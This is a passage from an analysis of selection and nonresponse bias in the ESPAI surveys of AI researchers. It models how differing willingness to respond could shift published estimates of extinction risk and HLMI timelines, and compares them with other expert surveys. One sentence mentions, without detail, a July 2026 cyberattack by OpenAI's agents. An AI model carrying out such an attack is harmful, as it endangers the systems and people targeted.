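The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the share with an opinion divided by the share without it. Dividing the odds among respondents by k gives the odds among everyone invited. If 40% of respondents hold the opinion, the odds among them are 0.67. If k is 2, the odds among everyone invited are half that, 0.33, so 25% of them hold the opinion.

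The response rate doesn't appear in the formula, but it limits how large k can be. At a 15% response rate, k can't be much above 10 in this example, because a higher k would require more than 100% of the people with the opinion to answer.

### The forum exchange on a threefold effect

People rarely put a number on the selection they suspect, but a commenter did in January 2024, after *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter, lilly, objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently if they had.

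Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked lilly how large the bias might be and gave an example. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer, he wrote, the 40% of respondents who gave a probability of 10% might represent only 20% of researchers (the formula gives 18%). He called this a significant revision, but probably comparable to other sources of error in the survey.

Christiano considered a threefold effect "implausibly large" and said he would be surprised by even a twofold one. The invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to affect participation that strongly.

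He also thought that a twofold effect would imply "a very serious piranha problem". The statistician Andrew Gelman and others use this term for how hard it is for many large effects on the same behaviour to coexist. If a person's opinion about risk, which is only loosely connected to the invitation, doubled the chance of answering, many other traits should have effects just as large. These effects would interfere with one another, and researchers would rarely find them all.

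As a more realistic guide, Christiano used the differences between demographic groups, which he put at a ratio of about 1.5. He suggested that if 40% of respondents were concerned, the true share might be 30% or 50%, which matches a ratio of about 1.5 in either direction.

lilly replied that a response rate below about 70% generally raises concerns about nonresponse bias, and cited medical journals that ask for at least 60%. That is a reason for caution, but since response rates predict bias poorly, it says little about the size of k. lilly also mentioned a computer science professor whose impression of colleagues' concern didn't match the survey. Grace had already asked why such impressions would be a less biased source, which is a fair question, because a professor's friends are not a random sample of the field either. lilly offered no estimate of the ratio.

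Christiano argues convincingly against a threefold effect, in which concerned researchers are three times as likely as others to respond. With a response rate of 15%, a third of the concerned researchers would have to answer an email that doesn't mention risk, but no wave of the ESPAI has had a response rate above about 21%. Correcting for a threefold effect would also cut the share by more than 20 percentage points, twice the gap between the highest and lowest shares across the different extinction questions in 2023.

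His case against a twofold effect is weaker. The piranha argument applies best to traits unrelated to a survey's topic, but opinions about AI risk are closely related to the future of AI, which the invitation did mention. Employment had a fairly large effect on response even without such a connection. If 30% of nonrespondents worked in industry, everyone else was about 1.8 times as likely to answer as industry researchers were.

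Other surveys suggest that selection ratios between 1.3 and 2 are realistic. In the telephone experiment with teachers, new parents and other groups, a matching topic raised the odds of cooperation by about 40%. At a response rate of 15%, this corresponds to a ratio of about 1.3. The two largest American vaccine surveys overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 and 14 points in mid-May 2021, when the true figure was about 60% of adults. If selection alone caused these errors, the ratios would be about 2.2 and 1.9, but gaps in the sampling frames and mistaken answers may have contributed. A twofold selection effect in the ESPAI therefore seems unlikely but possible.

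### Tipping points

The same formula can show how much selection would make a particular claim false. For the share among everyone invited to fall from p to some lower value t:

k = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [t ÷ (1 − t)]

A median falls below a threshold when fewer than half of people answer at or above it, so t is 50% and the formula becomes k = p ÷ (1 − p).

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome of HLMI a probability of at least 5%. The median for everyone invited would be below 5% if people with such estimates were more than about 1.4 times (57.8 ÷ 42.2) as likely to respond as the others. That would be the case if slightly more than 17% of them responded, compared with slightly less than 13% of the others.

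Far less selection would overturn the 2024 median of 10%. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the three extinction questions combined, so the tipping point is only 1.04. Response rates of 10.5% among people with such estimates and 10.1% among the others would be enough to bring the median down to the threshold. Even without selection, the margin of error on 1,489 answers is about 2.5 points, so chance alone could have put the share above 50%.

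Passing the tipping point wouldn't necessarily change the median by much. With a ratio of 1.1, 49% of everyone invited in 2024 would have given at least 10%, and the median would have been the next answer down, perhaps 8% or 5%. By Hanania's quartiles, no more than 75% of the answers were above 1%, so lowering the median to 1% would take a ratio of up to 3. Selection in the other direction would raise the median to 25% only if people who would give at least 25% were about 2.8 times less likely to respond than the others.

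Correcting for nonresponse would raise the 2023 median from 5% to 10% if people who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10% were about 1.6 times as likely to answer as those who put it at 10% or more. The 2023 median would therefore stay at or above 5% and below 10% after a correction for modest selection in either direction, but correcting for almost any selection in favour of worried people would lower the 2024 median.

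The next table shows what larger ratios would do to the published shares.

| Result among respondents | k = 0.67 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, at least 5% for an extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 67% | 58% | 48% | 41% | 31% |
| 2023, at least 10% for an extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 48% | 38% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| 2023, at least 10% on the general extinction question | 57% | 47% | 37% | 31% | 23% |
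| 2024, at least 10% on the extinction questions combined | 61% | 51% | 41% | 34% | 26% |

The ratio k can differ between rows because it averages over everyone at or above the threshold, and someone who puts the risk at 60% may be much keener to answer than someone who puts it at 10%. If selection mainly draws in people with very high estimates, it would distort the mean more than the share giving at least 5%.

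#### Whether only massive bias could matter

AI Impacts considers it unlikely that the survey's findings come from "massive bias in who responds" rather than from the views of researchers in general. But a ratio of 1.4 would be enough to change the 2023 median. That is smaller than the estimated difference between industry researchers and everyone else, and close to the ratio predicted from the experiment on survey topics.

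AI Impacts' main evidence is the 5% median among respondents who had barely thought about the subject. This is evidence that a small group of committed people didn't drive the result, but a ratio of 1.4 could arise without such a group, from a slight difference in willingness to respond among thousands of ordinary researchers.

"Massive bias" better describes the selection that would be needed if almost no researchers took the risk seriously. For the 2023 share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance to fall from 38% to 10%, researchers with such estimates would have had to be about 5.5 times as likely to respond as the others (k ≈ 5.5). Their response rate would have been about 57%, compared with 10% for the others. On the 2024 extinction questions, the ratio would have to be more than 9.

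Even assuming Christiano's threefold ratio, about a quarter of the researchers invited in 2024 would give extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a probability of at least 10%. The claim that many AI researchers don't dismiss the risk is therefore much more secure than any particular median estimate.

### Whether participation could explain changes between waves

Christiano argued that nonresponse is less of a problem for tracking how researchers' views change over time. He is right if k stays the same between waves, but if it changes, a survey can show a change of opinion that never happened.

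#### The rise in extinction estimates from 2023 to 2024

Combining the three versions of the extinction question in 2023 gives a share of 46.5% who answered at least 10%:

(1,321 × 47% + 661 × 51% + 655 × 41%) ÷ 2,637 = 46.5%

The share was 51% in 2024, up 4.5 percentage points from 2023. The margin of error on the difference is about three points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The mix of the three versions may have differed in 2024, but that probably matters little, because the 2023 share would have been 46.3% if equal numbers had answered each version.

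Selection could fairly easily explain the whole rise. The odds rose from 0.87 to 1.04, a factor of about 1.2. If opinions stayed the same, k must have risen by the same factor, for example from 1 to 1.2 or from 1.5 to 1.8.

A falling response rate could produce such a change. Suppose that 15% of researchers answered in 2023, regardless of their opinion. If the response rate then fell to 11.3% among those with estimates of at least 10% and to 9.4% among the others, the overall rate would be 10.3% and the share giving at least 10% would rise to 51%. The published data are equally compatible with worried researchers having become less willing to answer relative to the others, in which case the true rise would have been larger than 4.5 points.

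The two shares are comparable only if they use the same threshold. Many people answer exactly 10%, so the share giving "at least 10%" can be much higher than the share giving "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues use both wordings for the same 2023 figures. They write in one passage that 41% to 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but use "at least" 10% in the abstract and a chart.

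The 51% must be the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, rather than more than 10%. It comes from the control question, which had a published median of 10%. If more than half of the respondents had given more than 10%, the median would have been higher. Portfolio also uses "at least" for the 2024 figure, so the rise doesn't come from comparing different thresholds.

#### The fall from 2022 to 2023

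A larger change in the opposite direction took place a year earlier, on the question about the impact of HLMI. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. If selection explained the whole fall, k would have had to drop by a third.

Respondents who stopped partway could also explain the fall. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents answered this question. If none of the other 179 would have given 10% or more, the 2022 share would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, but if it held for only half of the 179 and the rest would have answered like the 559, it would still explain a good part of the fall.

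These results don't clearly show a steady trend. One measure of concern fell by ten points between two waves, and a similar measure rose by less than five points between the next two.

#### The shift in HLMI dates

Participation is a less likely explanation for the change in HLMI forecasts. The year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The organisers expanded from two venues to six between the surveys, so the most obvious way participation could explain the change is that authors from the four added venues expected faster progress.

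In the 2023 survey, HLMI forecasts from the original two venues and the added venues differed by only about a quarter of a year, so surveying only the original two would have shown almost the same shift in forecasts.

A change in the regional mix can't explain it either. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others. Even if the 2022 sample had included none of them, adding them at their 2023 share of 39% would have moved the overall forecast by only about four years.

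It is still possible that within each venue and region, people who expected HLMI soon became more willing to answer after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The selection ratio doesn't apply directly, because the published date comes from averaging respondents' probability curves, not from counting people. The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, though the real curve may have been nearer 40%. The 2023 forecast gave 50% by 2047, so selection would have to raise the average probability for that year by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points to explain the whole change.

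If every respondent had been certain either that HLMI would arrive by 2047 or that it wouldn't, k would have to rise by a factor of 1.5 to 2 to bring the average from 33–40% up to 50%. In reality, most people are uncertain, so replacing one respondent with another changes the average less, and k would have to rise by more. Such a large change in a little over a year would be surprising.

If the 2023 sample had simply contained more people who expect rapid progress, most of its forecasts for individual tasks should have moved earlier. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. These smaller changes don't rule out selection on long-range expectations, because researchers can agree about tasks in the near future while disagreeing widely about distant ones, as the regional comparison in 2016 showed.

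Portfolio reports that the date moved to 2042 in the 2024 wave. That wave used the same six venues as the 2023 wave, so a change of venues can't explain the shift. The shift was also less than half as large as the previous one, so a smaller change in participation could have produced it.

AI Impacts could test all these explanations by comparing the same people's answers across surveys. Many people publish at the same venues every year and are invited more than once, and private links would let the organisers match their answers if their promise of anonymity permits it. If people who answered in both 2023 and 2024 raised their extinction estimates about as much as the published results rose, a change in participation can't be the main cause. Repeat respondents may not represent the whole field, but comparing each person's answers removes the effect of different people taking part.

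### Models between the extremes

Worst-case bounds assume nothing about nonrespondents and support almost no conclusions. The published results in effect assume that nonrespondents hold the same opinions as respondents, which gives a precise answer that may be wrong. Statisticians have developed two kinds of model whose assumptions fall between these extremes.

#### Pattern-mixture models

A pattern-mixture model describes respondents and nonrespondents separately, then combines them in proportion to their numbers. The survey supplies the respondents' answers, and the analyst has to assume how the nonrespondents differ. The simplest version assumes a fixed difference d between the two groups' results:

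result for everyone invited = respondents' result − (1 − r) × d

This calculation uses the basic expression for nonresponse bias, with an assumed difference between respondents and nonrespondents in place of the unknown one. For the 2023 median to fall below 5%, the share who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would have to be about nine points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents (49% instead of 58%). For the 2024 median to fall below 10%, the corresponding difference need only be slightly more than one point.

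These tipping points are equivalent to the ratios of 1.4 and 1.04, but some people may find them easier to judge. Someone who knows the field may have little idea how much more willing worried researchers are to answer a survey, but may have a view on whether half of the nonrespondents would put the risk at 5% or more.

More detailed versions assume different gaps for different groups. An analyst might assume that nonrespondents in industry are ten points less worried than respondents in industry, while the gap among academics is only five points. This is more realistic if the analyst has evidence for each gap, such as answers from a follow-up of nonrespondents, but otherwise it only adds more guesses.

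#### Selection models

A selection model starts with the opinions of everyone invited and describes how a person's chance of answering depends on their opinion. The selection ratio is a very simple example, in which people whose estimates are above a threshold have one chance of answering and people below it have another. A more realistic model lets that chance rise gradually with a person's estimate.

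The table shows this for an invented survey in which equal numbers of respondents gave each of four answers. People at each level are 1.2 times as likely to respond as people at the level below. Dividing the number of respondents at each level by their relative likelihood of responding gives the distribution among everyone invited.

| Estimate of the risk | Share of respondents | Relative willingness to answer | Share of everyone invited |
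|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 1.00 | 32% |
| 5% | 25% | 1.20 | 27% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.44 | 22% |
| 40% | 25% | 1.73 | 19% |

Half of the respondents give 10% or more, but only 41% of everyone invited would, and the mean would fall from 14% to about 11%. Each step is small, but together they are equivalent to a selection ratio of about 1.4 at the 10% threshold.

The analyst has to choose the shape of the relationship between worry and willingness to respond, as well as its strength. Willingness might rise steadily with worry, as in the table, or be highest at both extremes of worry because convinced pessimists and convinced sceptics both want to be heard. In the second case, the survey would overstate how divided the field is, but its median might be nearly correct.

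A well-known selection model, developed by the economist James Heckman in the 1970s, estimates the selection from the data. It uses one equation for whether a person answers and another for what the answer would be, and allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. To estimate that correlation reliably, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether people answer but not their opinions. Randomly assigned payments could provide one.

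Without such a variable, the estimate depends almost entirely on an assumption about the distribution of opinions. The standard version assumes the unexplained parts follow a bell curve. That assumption is a poor fit for answers to the ESPAI's extinction questions, which can't go below 0% and cluster at round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. The uneven shape of the answers could therefore show up in the model as false evidence of selection.

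#### Reporting a range

Analysts cannot use either kind of model to infer nonrespondents' views from respondents' answers alone. A model with no selection and one with strong selection can fit the published data equally well, because they differ only in their assumptions about nonrespondents. Analysts therefore usually repeat the calculation under a range of assumptions and report how the result changes.

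For example, an analyst might consider selection ratios between 0.8 and 2 plausible for the ESPAI. The upper limit allows for an effect about as strong as in the vaccine surveys, and the lower one for sceptics being somewhat more eager to answer. The 2023 share of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would then be between 23% and 43%, instead of the published 38%. The 2024 share giving at least 10% on the extinction questions would be between 34% and 57%. That range is more than four times as wide as the one from sampling error, and it depends on the analyst's choice of limits, which others can dispute and replace.

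## Do the surveys overstate or understate concern?

Most published criticism of the ESPAI is that it exaggerates how worried AI researchers are about extinction. Much of it dates from January 2024, when newspapers reported the 5% median from the 2023 wave. Scientific American interviewed four critics and asked Katja Grace about some of their objections. Some of the objections concern the questions, and others concern the people missing from the results.

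### The organisers' ties and funding

According to Scientific American, AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Some researchers suspect that this background influenced how the organisers framed the extinction questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's work on AI, said some people in the field dislike the focus on existential risk because they think it takes attention away from other issues.

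Grace told the magazine that this kind of criticism is hard to prevent. She said that she had written an essay on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she adds that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. Much of the money raised for the survey goes to the respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then introduce bias on purpose.

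That is a good answer to suspicions of deliberate distortion. It doesn't rule out an unintended effect, because people who consider extinction an important subject are more likely to write questions about it, but this would affect the survey's content, not who answers it. Funding could affect participation only if invited researchers knew about it, and Grace and colleagues don't list funders among what the 2023 invitation mentioned.

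Personal ties could affect participation more directly. Grace says that friends mention taking the survey and that she usually recognises a very small fraction of the respondents' names. If 30 friends had answered in 2023 and all had given probabilities of at least 10%, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so by less than one percentage point.

### Objections to the questions

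Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), told Scientific American that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions in which respondents must assume that HLMI will exist one day, which not every AI researcher believes. He argued that almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

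His objection applies to only some of the questions. In 2023, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist when answering the question about its long-run impact, and 38% of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. The general extinction question didn't require that assumption, so someone who thinks HLMI is impossible could answer 0%, yet 47% gave at least 10%. The two questions describe the bad outcome differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption, but the high estimates don't seem to depend on it.

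The order of the questions could still have affected the answers. Respondents reached the general question about extinction near the end, after questions about powerful machines and their dangers, which may have made a catastrophe seem more plausible. The organisers could measure this effect by asking a random group the extinction question first.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Van Erven's participation shows that some people who dislike the questions still answer them, so the results include at least some sceptics.

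Another objection is that the answers are a poor guide to the danger itself. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and Grace and colleagues agree that AI researchers are experts in AI rather than in forecasting. This objection is separate from nonresponse bias, because a survey can accurately represent researchers' opinions even if those opinions are wrong.

### Critics who did not answer

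The survey's critics suspect that some sceptics decline to take part because of their opinions. Dietterich, a sceptic who declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions, is a documented example. The two people who gave opinion-related reasons for refusing in 2024 are similar cases.

Refusals like these would make the extinction estimates too high, as would extra eagerness to respond among safety researchers. Grace replies that both groups are small. A few eager respondents can't explain the 5% median, but a modest difference in willingness to respond among ordinary researchers could, and her reply doesn't rule that out.

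Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she did not answer for a different reason. She generally ignores emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people, who get less email, and people who are keen to be heard. Her guess about junior people fits the organisers' comparisons, but it has little effect on the results because senior and junior respondents gave similar answers. Attracting people who are keen to be heard could matter more, but the direction of the bias is unclear because they may include both convinced pessimists and convinced sceptics.

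Some refusals could make the survey understate concern. A worried researcher might refuse because she thinks publishing early dates for HLMI will encourage companies to race towards it. AI Impacts doesn't report any such refusal. A researcher may also refuse because she thinks long-term risks distract from discrimination or the loss of privacy. She may be very concerned about AI, and her absence would make the survey overstate concern about extinction while understating concern about the harms she cares about.

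### People whom nobody invited

Mitchell also criticised the choice of venues. The ESPAI doesn't draw on AI ethics conferences such as FAccT and AIES, so people who publish only there are outside the sampling frame and never receive an invitation. Higher payments or more reminders would not bring them into the survey.

The effect on the extinction results is probably small because these conferences are small. Suppose including them had added 1,000 people to the 2023 list of about 20,000, and none of those people would have given a probability of 10% or more on the general extinction question. If they had answered at the same rate as everyone else, the published 47% would have been about 45%. Leaving these conferences out probably understates concern about fairness or surveillance, since people who specialise in these problems are likely to be more worried about them.

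#### Researchers at frontier companies

The strongest argument that the surveys understate concern is that they include too few researchers from the frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI systems. The 2024 wave's organisers think it probably underrepresents these researchers, who publish less and less at the six venues. Industry researchers on the list also had a low response rate, which adds to the shortage.

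This would make the extinction estimates too low only if frontier researchers are more worried than others, and some of them certainly are. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. It also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

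Such statements come from people who chose to speak out, as do the interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that published 12 of its 22 recorded conversations with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half, and another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10% or more. Smartmania reports that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and safety teams were overrepresented.

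Broader evidence is weaker and points in no clear direction. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents in industry and academia had the same median on the extinction questions, but "industry" includes many companies that don't build frontier systems. People who consider the work very dangerous may avoid or leave frontier developers, as Coxon did. Others join because they hope to make the technology safer. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks.

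Even if the missing frontier researchers held very different opinions, including them would have a limited effect on results for the whole field. If they made up 5% of all AI researchers, and 80% of them gave extinction or similar disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, the 2024 share giving that answer would rise from 51% to about 52.5%.

Their absence matters much more for claims about the people who build the most advanced systems. These people know about systems that their companies haven't released, so their opinions may deserve more weight than their share of the field. The ESPAI can't confirm or refute Coxon's description of them. To check it, organisers would need a random sample of employees, and only the companies have complete staff lists.

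### Whether researchers are too optimistic about progress

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the people surveyed may also be too optimistic about their own field. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to make a career of it. This selection happens before the survey, so the bias would remain even if every AI researcher responded. The results would accurately represent the field's views, but the forecast dates could still be too early.

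The ESPAI results give this criticism only limited support. The forecast date for an even chance of HLMI moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 wave to 2042 in the 2024 wave, whereas researchers who were too optimistic would normally have had to postpone their forecasts as time passed. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, 60% of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said the first half.

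Forecasts for individual tasks, by contrast, mostly moved later. Of the 18 tasks from the 2016 questionnaire that Grace and colleagues compare with later waves, respondents in those waves gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. The 2016 forecasts may have been too optimistic. But the organisers kept all the old tasks, including any they thought AI could already do, and respondents who didn't know that a task was already feasible would have given a future date.

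Experts expect more progress than the public does, but less than the heads of AI companies do. Portfolio cites both findings from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of monthly surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. In 71% of the forecasts, the public expected less progress than the experts did. Experts may differ from the public because they are biased or because they know more, and we can't tell which until the outcome is known.

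Optimism about when HLMI will arrive doesn't necessarily affect estimates of risk. The ESPAI's question about the long-run impact of HLMI is conditional on its arrival, so it makes no difference whether respondents expect it in ten years or a hundred. Early dates could raise answers to one of the four questions, the version of the extinction question that sets a limit of 100 years, but only for people who think HLMI might take about a century or longer.

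### Results from other surveys

Surveys by other organisers offer a partial check because they used different invitations and often different lists. In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the AAAI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online survey of researchers that the news site Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an assessment by experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The table shows these results alongside those of surveys discussed earlier.

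| Survey | Who answered | What the organisers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows | When superintelligence will arrive | 92.5%: in more than 25 years, or never |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | NLP researchers, open call | Whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% agreed |
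| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at six venues | Chance of an extremely bad outcome of HLMI | Median 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | Main concern, in the respondent's own words | 3% named existential risk |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Authors at six venues | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than 270 experts | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years | 10% |
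| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Whether self-improving AI could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% "very", 33.3% "somewhat" plausible |

#### A poll about dates

Etzioni published his results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline denying that experts consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that many AI researchers are worried. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

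Etzioni's result doesn't conflict with other forecasts from the time. The 2016 ESPAI reported a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, so a typical respondent to that survey could also have chosen "more than 25 years". Müller and Bostrom had reported a median of 2040 to 2050, which was 24 to 34 years away in 2016. Etzioni's question was also about superintelligence, which is more demanding than human-level AI.

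Selection explains little of the disagreement, because Etzioni's survey asked about timing rather than risk. Selection could still have skewed the answers on timing. The response rate was 41%, so the share of all 193 fellows who would have chosen one of the two latest options could be anywhere from 38% to 97%. AAAI fellows are also elected senior researchers, so they don't represent the whole field.

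#### A similar question with a lower result

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is the most useful comparison because it used nearly the same question as the ESPAI, drew on the same two conferences as the 2016 wave, and had a similar response rate. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves.

Differences in who answered could explain this. A median of 2% means that fewer than half of the respondents gave 5% or more, while 57.8% did so in 2023. For selection alone to produce that gap, worried researchers' willingness to answer, relative to that of others, must have been at least 1.4 times as high in 2023 as in 2019. There is no obvious reason for such a change between 2016 and 2019, when the conferences and response rates were almost the same.

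Wording is at least as good an explanation. Zhang and colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The ESPAI's HLMI does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang's respondents were therefore asked about less capable machines, which they may reasonably have considered less dangerous.

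Chance could have contributed too. If about as many people answered this question as gave usable forecasts (296), the margin of error on the share giving at least 5% would be nearly six percentage points. Because people choose round numbers, a change of that size in that share can move the median from 5% to 2%.

The result is also relevant to the criticism of the organisers' ties. Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, who worked on the 2019 survey, also co-authored the paper on the 2016 ESPAI, so having some of the same organisers evidently didn't guarantee the same level of concern.

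#### A main concern is not a probability

The 3% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey isn't directly comparable with the ESPAI's much higher results, because O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about researchers' main concern. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance but worries more about misinformation would not be among the 3%. Portfolio likewise says that the result doesn't refute the ESPAI's figures.

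ESPAI respondents rank their concerns similarly. In the 2024 wave, 83% considered the spread of false information through AI a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% felt that way about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Although the headline figures of the two surveys seem to conflict, in both surveys most researchers worry more about misuse and social harm than about losing control of AI.

Selection is unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and the ESPAI's results. If people whose main concern was existential risk had been half as likely as others to answer O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, their share of the whole population would be about 6%.

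#### Different catastrophes

Organisers also ask about different events. The experts consulted for the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without additional safeguards. NDTV reports that they counted any event causing more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a very costly computer failure could qualify without killing anyone. The ESPAI's 2024 median was also 10%, but the match is a coincidence because the two figures describe different events.

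The 36% in the 2022 survey of language researchers is also close to the 38% in the 2023 ESPAI who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. But the questions again differed. Michael and colleagues asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI systems could cause such a catastrophe this century. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might agree or disagree, depending on how they understand "plausible".

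The survey by Michael and colleagues covered many disputes within the field, so interest in extreme risks was probably not the main reason people took it. That makes strong selection on this question less likely. However, the organisers recruited through an open call, which lets people with strong opinions answer and encourage others to do so. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), which describes a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, warns that people worried about crowdworkers using language models were more likely to take part. If worried researchers had been twice as likely as others to answer the survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% among respondents would mean 22% in the field.

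#### Small and hand-picked groups

Cybernews surveyed only 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. More than half of them wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In the 2024 ESPAI, 34% of respondents said a slower pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34% chose a faster pace.

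The difference has at least three possible causes. For selection alone to account for it, the response rate of people who favour a slowdown, relative to that of others, would have to have been about twice as high in the Cybernews survey as in the ESPAI. The wording also differed, since Cybernews asked about frontier AI and the ESPAI about the global pace of development. Opinions may also have changed in the 22 months between the surveys, which included the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The Cybernews result can't show how much each cause contributed, because it has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points and no published comparison with nonrespondents.

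A question that allows only one answer can hide the concern of respondents who expect a good outcome but still see a serious risk of a bad one. On AI's long-term impact, Playtech reports that 48.5% of respondents expected a very or fairly good effect on humanity and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one, but the share who saw a serious risk may be higher than 9.7%. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents considered good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

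The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel choose its members instead of working from a complete list. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says they look for prominent experts whom policymakers would want to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at frontier companies. This can include people missing from the ESPAI's frame. But the results depend on whom the organisers choose, so even a 100% response rate would not make them an estimate of what AI researchers in general think.

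That mix could matter a lot because the panel's members disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that one quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Replacing a tenth of the panel, all from the first group, with people who share the second group's view would lower the average by about five percentage points.

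The panel's questions about catastrophe are also more concrete. A Greek report by Insider.gr on a *Bloomberg* article describes a question from spring 2026 about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Unlike the ESPAI's extinction questions, this question excludes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their fate, and it counts disasters far short of extinction. Its result could therefore be higher or lower than the ESPAI's for reasons unrelated to who answered.

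#### How people express very small chances

Wording can affect results far more than any realistic amount of selection. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, cites a 2023 study by the institute in which a change of wording altered the estimated risk by a factor of 750,000. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into about one in 15 million.

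In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace describes the same result. The organisers had given some respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that the result undermines the ESPAI, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. If the high numbers came from carelessness, these respondents should have given lower ones.

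Her reply makes it unlikely that most people who answered 5% meant a tiny probability, but it doesn't show that they would have given 5% in another format. If the effect also occurs among AI researchers, the choice of format could matter far more than nonresponse. The organisers could test this by giving a random subset of respondents the "1 in X" version.

### Which results are most exposed to selection

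Selection effects could undermine some claims about researchers' concern much more than others. The next table applies selection ratios of 1.5, 2 and 3 to results that Portfolio reports from the 2024 wave.

| Result in the 2024 wave | Published | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial or extreme concern about false information | 83% | 76% | 71% | 62% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about manipulation of public opinion | 77% | 69% | 63% | 53% |
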